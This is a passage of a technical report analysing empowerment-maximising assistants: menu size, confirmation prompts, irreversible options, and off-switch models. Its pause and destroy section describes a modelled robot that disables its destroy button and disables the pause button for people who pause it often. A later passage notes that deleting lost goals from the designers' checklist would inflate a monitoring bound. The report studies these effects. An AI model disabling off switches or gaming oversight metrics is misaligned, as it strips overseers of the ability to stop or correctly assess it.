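All k goals are equally attainable, so the person's power is the base-2 logarithm of k × p^ζ, where ζ is the reliability preference. The logarithm doesn't affect which menu is best, so we can compare menus by k × p^ζ itself, the score. One more button raises the logarithm of k by about 1/k and lowers that of p^ζ by about ζ ÷ (e^β + k − 1). The two changes cancel when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which gives

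best k = (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1).

For example, if e^β is 21 (β is about 3.04) and ζ is 2, the best menu has 20 buttons. The person gets the right lamp 52.5% of the time, for a score of 5.5. That is as good as having 5.5 options that never fail. With 8 buttons they succeed 75% of the time and score 4.5, and with 100 they succeed 17.5% of the time and score 3.1. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would install every button it could, because log₂ k rises with each button added.

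Any menu of 15 to 30 buttons scores within about 4% of the best, but the best size changes greatly with β. It is about 6 buttons at β = 2 and 54 at β = 4. At β = 1, the value in most of the commuter examples, it is two. The stakes matter just as much. If every lamp were worth 2 instead of 1, e^β would become e^(2β), or 441, and the best menu would grow from 20 buttons to 440. Heitzig and Potham's measure scores every goal from 0 to 1, so it doesn't reflect that some goals matter more to the person. A designer would have to account for this by giving the person a different β for each goal, which Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version allows.

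The designer also chooses ζ. The best menu has 10 buttons at ζ = 3 and 40 at ζ = 1.5. As ζ approaches 1, the limit on the number of buttons disappears.

### The same lapses under other assumptions

Suppose the assistant has only seen this person use the panel with 8 buttons, where they succeed 75% of the time, and is trying to predict what would happen with more buttons. The table gives the score at ζ = 2 under five sets of assumptions, all matched to that 75%. The first row is Heitzig and Potham's result, and the others are this report's calculations.

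| Assumption about the person | 8 buttons | 20 buttons | 100 buttons | Best menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors, fixed β | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 20 |
| Fixed price per bit, effort not counted | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 20 |
| Fixed price per bit, effort counted | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Fixed capacity of 1.49 bits | 4.5 | 6.4 | 13.3 | As many as possible |
| Stable habits, each person scored separately | 6.0 | 10.5 | 17.5 | As many as possible |

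The fixed-capacity row needs a formula for how much information success requires. To pick the right one of k equally likely lamps with probability p, a person has to process at least

log₂ k − h(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(k − 1) bits,

where h(p) is the entropy of an outcome that is right with probability p and wrong otherwise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same expression, which comes from a result called Fano's inequality, to bound how much a person's behaviour must reveal about their goal. Being right 75% of the time with 8 buttons takes 1.49 bits. Someone who can process 1.49 bits per decision, and no more, will be right 56.5% of the time with 20 buttons and 36.5% of the time with 100. Their score rises with every button added.

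A person with a fixed β does much worse on the long menu because they process less information, only 0.51 bits with 100 buttons compared with 1.31 with 20. If β reflects a fixed effort per bit, processing less is sensible, because each bit improves the chance of success less on a longer menu. The person with a fixed capacity still uses all of it, so the β that fits their choices rises from 3.0 with 8 buttons to 4.0 with 100.

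Counting effort has the opposite effect. After Gottwald and Braun's charge for information, each goal on the panel has a net value of

(1/β) × ln((e^β + k − 1) ÷ k).

If this net value replaces p in the score, the best menu has 5 buttons. The person with a fixed capacity would score just as badly if the assistant deducted effort for their 1.49 bits at the same rate. Their score would fall from 1.4 with 8 buttons to less than 0.1 with 100. Heitzig and Potham's own measure ignores effort, so an assistant built on it would offer 20 buttons even to someone who found choosing among them exhausting.

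So it matters little whether we call the lapses noise or a sensible allocation of attention, since independent errors and a fixed penalty per bit of information give identical scores. A fixed penalty and a fixed capacity lead to opposite decisions about which options to keep, even though they belong to the same theory. The assistant's decision depends on what stays fixed when the menu grows, whether the same lapse recurs, and whether the person's effort counts against the menu's score.

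A shorter menu isn't always better when thinking takes more effort, either. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) models a seller whose most profitable menu can grow from two items to three, counting the option to buy nothing, when thinking takes buyers more effort. A seller has different aims from an assistant, so this is only a reason not to assume that the effect on menu length is always in the same direction.

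### Scoring habits before averaging

The row for stable habits applies if people form a separate habit for each lamp and those habits are right as often as a softmax chooser would be. This is roughly what Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution implies when α is close to 0 and β is scaled to match. With 8 buttons, a typical person always gets six of the lamps when they want them and never gets the other two, so their score is 6 × 1² + 2 × 0², or 6.

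Different people miss different lamps. If the assistant averages over people first, each lamp has a success rate of 75%, and the score is 8 × 0.75², or 4.5. That score describes a person who is unreliable with all eight lamps, but each person in the group either always succeeds or always fails with a given lamp. Because a ζ above 1 penalises uncertain success, averaging first makes the score too low. The assistant should therefore calculate the score for each possible set of habits and then average the scores.

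Calculated in that order, the average score is k × p for any ζ. It rises with each added button and approaches 21. Real habits are less rigid than this, so a real person's score would probably lie between the independent and the fully stable figures.

Habits can still be harmful, since someone who can never get two of the lamps may badly want one of them. But removing buttons would be a poor remedy, because it would take away lamps the person can get reliably. If the person always confuses the same two buttons, the assistant would do better to swap them.

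### A higher score can mean fewer successes

Even when β is fixed, the scores make cutting a menu from 100 buttons to 20 look better than it is. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of 100 lamps. With the full panel, they get the right one 17.5% of the time. After the cut, the lamp they want is available only 20% of the time, and they find it in 52.5% of those cases, so they succeed 10.5% of the time overall. The score rises from 3.1 to 5.5 even though the person gets what they want less often.

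The reliability preference causes this, and there is a reasonable argument for it. It is hard to plan around a panel that gives the wrong result four times in five. Lighting the wrong lamp may also do harm, which this example leaves out. Still, the menu formula is a result about dependability and doesn't show that people achieve more with fewer options.

Pruning looks much better if the assistant knows which lamps people rarely want. If the 20 remaining lamps covered 80% of what this person wanted, the person would succeed 42% of the time, compared with 17.5% before. Pruning to these 20 lamps raises the success rate whenever they cover more than a third of what the person wants. But the assistant needs to know something about people's goals to judge this, and empowerment was attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge.

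### Asking for confirmation

An assistant can also guard against mistakes by asking the person to confirm. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and names the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot acts only after k identical answers in a row. If the answers within a round differ, the person starts again. Waiting has a price, set by the discount factor γ, here 0.99. For an error rate of ε, attainment is

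γᵏ × (1 − ε)ᵏ ÷ (1 − γᵏ × m),

where m is the chance of mixed answers, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ. Attainment is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once (k = 1), 0.964 with two identical answers and 0.958 with three. The best choice is therefore k = 2, which means asking back once. The question reduces the chance of ending up with the wrong task from 10% to 1.2%.

In the 2025 version of the same example, Heitzig and Potham found that the robot would ask back twice. The only difference is that the earlier formula doesn't discount the final, successful round. The first question has a large benefit, but whether a second is worthwhile depends on details like this.

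The calculation also relies on errors being independent, so a person is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. If the mistake is a habit, the person will name the wrong task and then confirm it, so asking only causes delay and the best robot obeys at once. By this report's calculation, asking is worthwhile if independent slips make up more than about 1% of answers, however many people also have bad habits. To catch a habitual mistake, the robot has to ask a different question, such as "This will delete the only copy. Is that what you want?"

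Limited attention leads to a similar conclusion. A person who remembers their first answer has no reason to work it out again, so a bare "Are you sure?" adds nothing unless each decision comes with a fresh allowance of attention. If effort counts, the number of answers also matters. Asking back once raises the average from one answer to 2.4, and the benefit disappears if the effort of each extra answer outweighs about 5% of the value of getting the right task. People who know a question is coming may also take less care with their first answer, which would raise the error rate above what the robot measured before it began asking.

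### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their robot would let a person stop it. One button pauses the robot until the person restarts it, and another destroys it permanently. Either button adds to the person's power because they might want to stop the robot, but they lose its help while it is inactive. The robot assumes that the person will pause it with a fixed probability p whenever the pause button works, and destroy it with a fixed probability q whenever the destroy button works.

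For most values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. In one example, the person's power from everything else is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. Unless q is negligible, the robot keeps the pause button only when p is below about 1 in 11.

In this model the person is no more likely to press a button when the robot is about to do something bad. The robot values the button as one more goal the person can reach, and gives no weight to the possibility that the person has seen a problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this assumption matters. Its robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure whether its plan is good. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person decides at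 random, with a fixed probability, the robot never gains by letting them decide. If the person is more likely to allow good plans than bad ones, it may gain a good deal.

In an example constructed for this report, the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 2 points to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 points on average. A person who chooses by softmax with β = 1 allows the good plan 88% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so leaving the decision to them is worth 1.16 points. This person stops the robot in 35% of cases. Leaving the decision to someone who stops it equally often, but at random, is worth only 0.52 points. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch for the first person and disable it for the second.

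Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a case in which a robot should ignore the off switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off button, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it. In their softmax model, the robot has more reason to leave the decision to the person when it is uncertain about their preferences and less when the person is error-prone. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, similarly find that a robot that learns preferences from a boundedly rational person's choices will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

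Independent slips with the pause button do little harm, because the person can undo them at the next step. Persistent behaviour is a bigger problem. A robot that learned each person's p from experience would keep the pause button for people who hardly ever used it and disable it for anyone who paused the robot more often than about one time in 11. Some of those people might be pressing out of habit, but others would have good reasons. Under an information-cost model, a low p could also mean that checking on the robot takes too much effort. In that case, the robot should make its plans easier to inspect, which would reduce mistaken presses and make justified ones more likely.

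The threshold also falls as people come to depend on the robot. The more power they would lose without its help, the less readily it lets them pause it. Heitzig and Potham suggest building in the assumption that the robot may break down at any time, which gives it a reason to avoid making people so dependent.

### Options that can't be undone

The case for withholding an option is strongest when a single mistake is permanent. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put a person into an irreversible coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power because they can attain one more goal. For someone who can otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step.

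The threshold is so low because the risk recurs. Someone with an independent 1% chance of taking the pill each day would have a 97% chance of taking it within a year. If instead 1% of people had a fixed tendency to take it and the rest never would, only 1% would have taken it after a year. If tendencies were fixed in this way, by this report's calculation, the robot would provide the pill when fewer than about one person in 10,000 had the tendency, a limit roughly a hundred times less strict.

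The same reasoning applies to a button that deletes an archive or sends a large payment, though nobody should use this formula to settle a question about coma pills. An assistant that treats a person's lapses as independent will predict an eventual disaster and withhold irreversible options even from people who would never misuse them. An assistant that treats the lapses as stable could make the opposite error and trust someone who has only been lucky so far.

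### Other ways to help

Besides removing options from a menu that is too long, an assistant could rearrange them, suggest one, label them better or give the person more time. Whether these alternatives work depends on what causes the person's lapses, and this report's calculations for the 100-button panel show how much the cause matters.

Grouping helps a person who makes independent errors at each step. Suppose the assistant arranges the buttons in ten groups of ten. Someone with the same β who correctly foresees their later errors succeeds 34% of the time instead of 17.5%. The score is 11.5, about twice that of the 20-button menu, and every option is still available. But if the errors come from a fixed penalty per bit of information processed, the person still succeeds 17.5% of the time, because splitting a decision into stages doesn't change the total Shannon information it requires. Grouping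 would help this person only if it also made the information easier to take in, for instance through clear headings.

People with stable habits may be worse off if the assistant rearranges their options in any way. Someone who presses the third button from memory will get the wrong lamp if the assistant has moved the one they want to the top. The same problem occurs when familiar software changes its layout.

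In an information-cost model, a suggestion works by changing the person's default. Suppose one preselected button gets half of the default probability and the other 99 share the rest. The person then succeeds 95% of the time when the suggestion is right and 10% when it is wrong, which is better than no suggestion if the assistant is right more than about 9% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, a suggestion has no effect because choices depend only on the options' values. Suggestions also bring back the need to guess the person's goal, although a wrong guess does less damage than removing the option the person wants.

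Clearer labels can help under every reading, by making mistakes rarer, information easier to process or a bad habit more noticeable. If better labels raised β by 12%, from 3.04 to 3.41, a panel of 100 buttons would score as well as one of 20 did before. The assistant could still raise the score by removing buttons, but it would gain less by doing so.

Labels can also let a few buttons serve many goals. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot with a limited number of buttons, each committing it to a whole plan. The robot sorts the person's possible goals into groups and finds a good plan for each group. It then regroups the goals by which plan serves them best, and repeats the process until the results barely change. This works as long as one plan can serve several goals reasonably well.

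More time helps when a lack of time limits the person. If extra time doubled the capacity of someone who can process 1.49 bits, their success rate with 100 buttons would rise from 36.5% to 59%. Someone who has no deadline, and for whom each bit takes a fixed amount of effort, already takes as long as they find worthwhile, so they wouldn't use more. A person with a firm habit may not use the extra time either, unless something prompts them to reconsider.

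### The costs of being wrong

An assistant choosing between a menu of 20 buttons and one of 100 can make a mistake either way. If it assumes a fixed β and prunes to 20, the person loses 1.1 bits of goal-attainment power when they actually have a fixed capacity, and 0.7 bits when they have stable habits. If it keeps all 100 and the person actually has a fixed β, they lose 0.8 bits compared with the shorter menu. These losses are too similar to justify caution on the basis of the table alone. When effort is taken into account, keeping 100 buttons is by far the worse mistake, because the best menu of 5 would give the person 2 bits more.

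The case for pruning is therefore serious. A person who gets the wrong result four times in five has little control, even if every result is on the menu. A long menu may also stop people from looking at all. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) models someone who searches for a prize among several boxes without knowing how likely it is to be in any of them, and who guards against the worst case. As boxes are added, this person becomes less likely to start searching, and the expected number of boxes they open rises at first and then falls. The paper cites similar evidence from online shops, where showing more recommended products at first increased purchases and then reduced them. The evidence on choice overload is mixed, but an assistant that can do thousands of things has to leave most of them off the first screen anyway.

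Removing an option also stops the assistant from learning about it, a disadvantage the scores don't capture. With 20 buttons, a person with a fixed β succeeds 52.5% of the time and one with a fixed capacity 56.5%. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence, the assistant would need to observe about 1,200 choices and know what the person wanted each time. With 100 buttons, the rates are 17.5% and 36.5%, and about 40 such choices would be enough. An assistant that removes buttons early because it assumes a fixed β therefore loses its easiest way to discover that the assumption is wrong. It would do better to try the long menu first, or to hide the extra buttons behind a "more" button and observe who uses it.

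Hiding options instead of removing them also protects those that people ignore now but may need once the stakes rise or information becomes easier to get. A fire exit, for example, is worth keeping even if it goes unused for 20 years. A person can still find a hidden option when circumstances change, although they may not think to look.

Designers could also monitor how much control people keep after a change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much people's behaviour reveals about their goals, and suggest computing it from the logs of a working system. The bound depends on how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and on how many of the possible goals a typical interaction satisfies, whether or not the person intended them. It is high when people achieve their goals far more often than they would by chance.

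For the person with a fixed β and 100 equally likely goals, the bound falls from 0.51 to 0.23 bits when the assistant prunes the menu to 20 options, correctly reflecting that they succeed less often. Goal-attainment power rises instead, because goals that become unreachable drop out of the sum. But if the assistant also deletes the 80 lost goals from the list that the designers check against, the bound appears to rise to 1.31 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the estimate depends on the list of goals, and they intend it for measurement, not as a target for training. The designers would have to finalize the list before the assistant removes any options.
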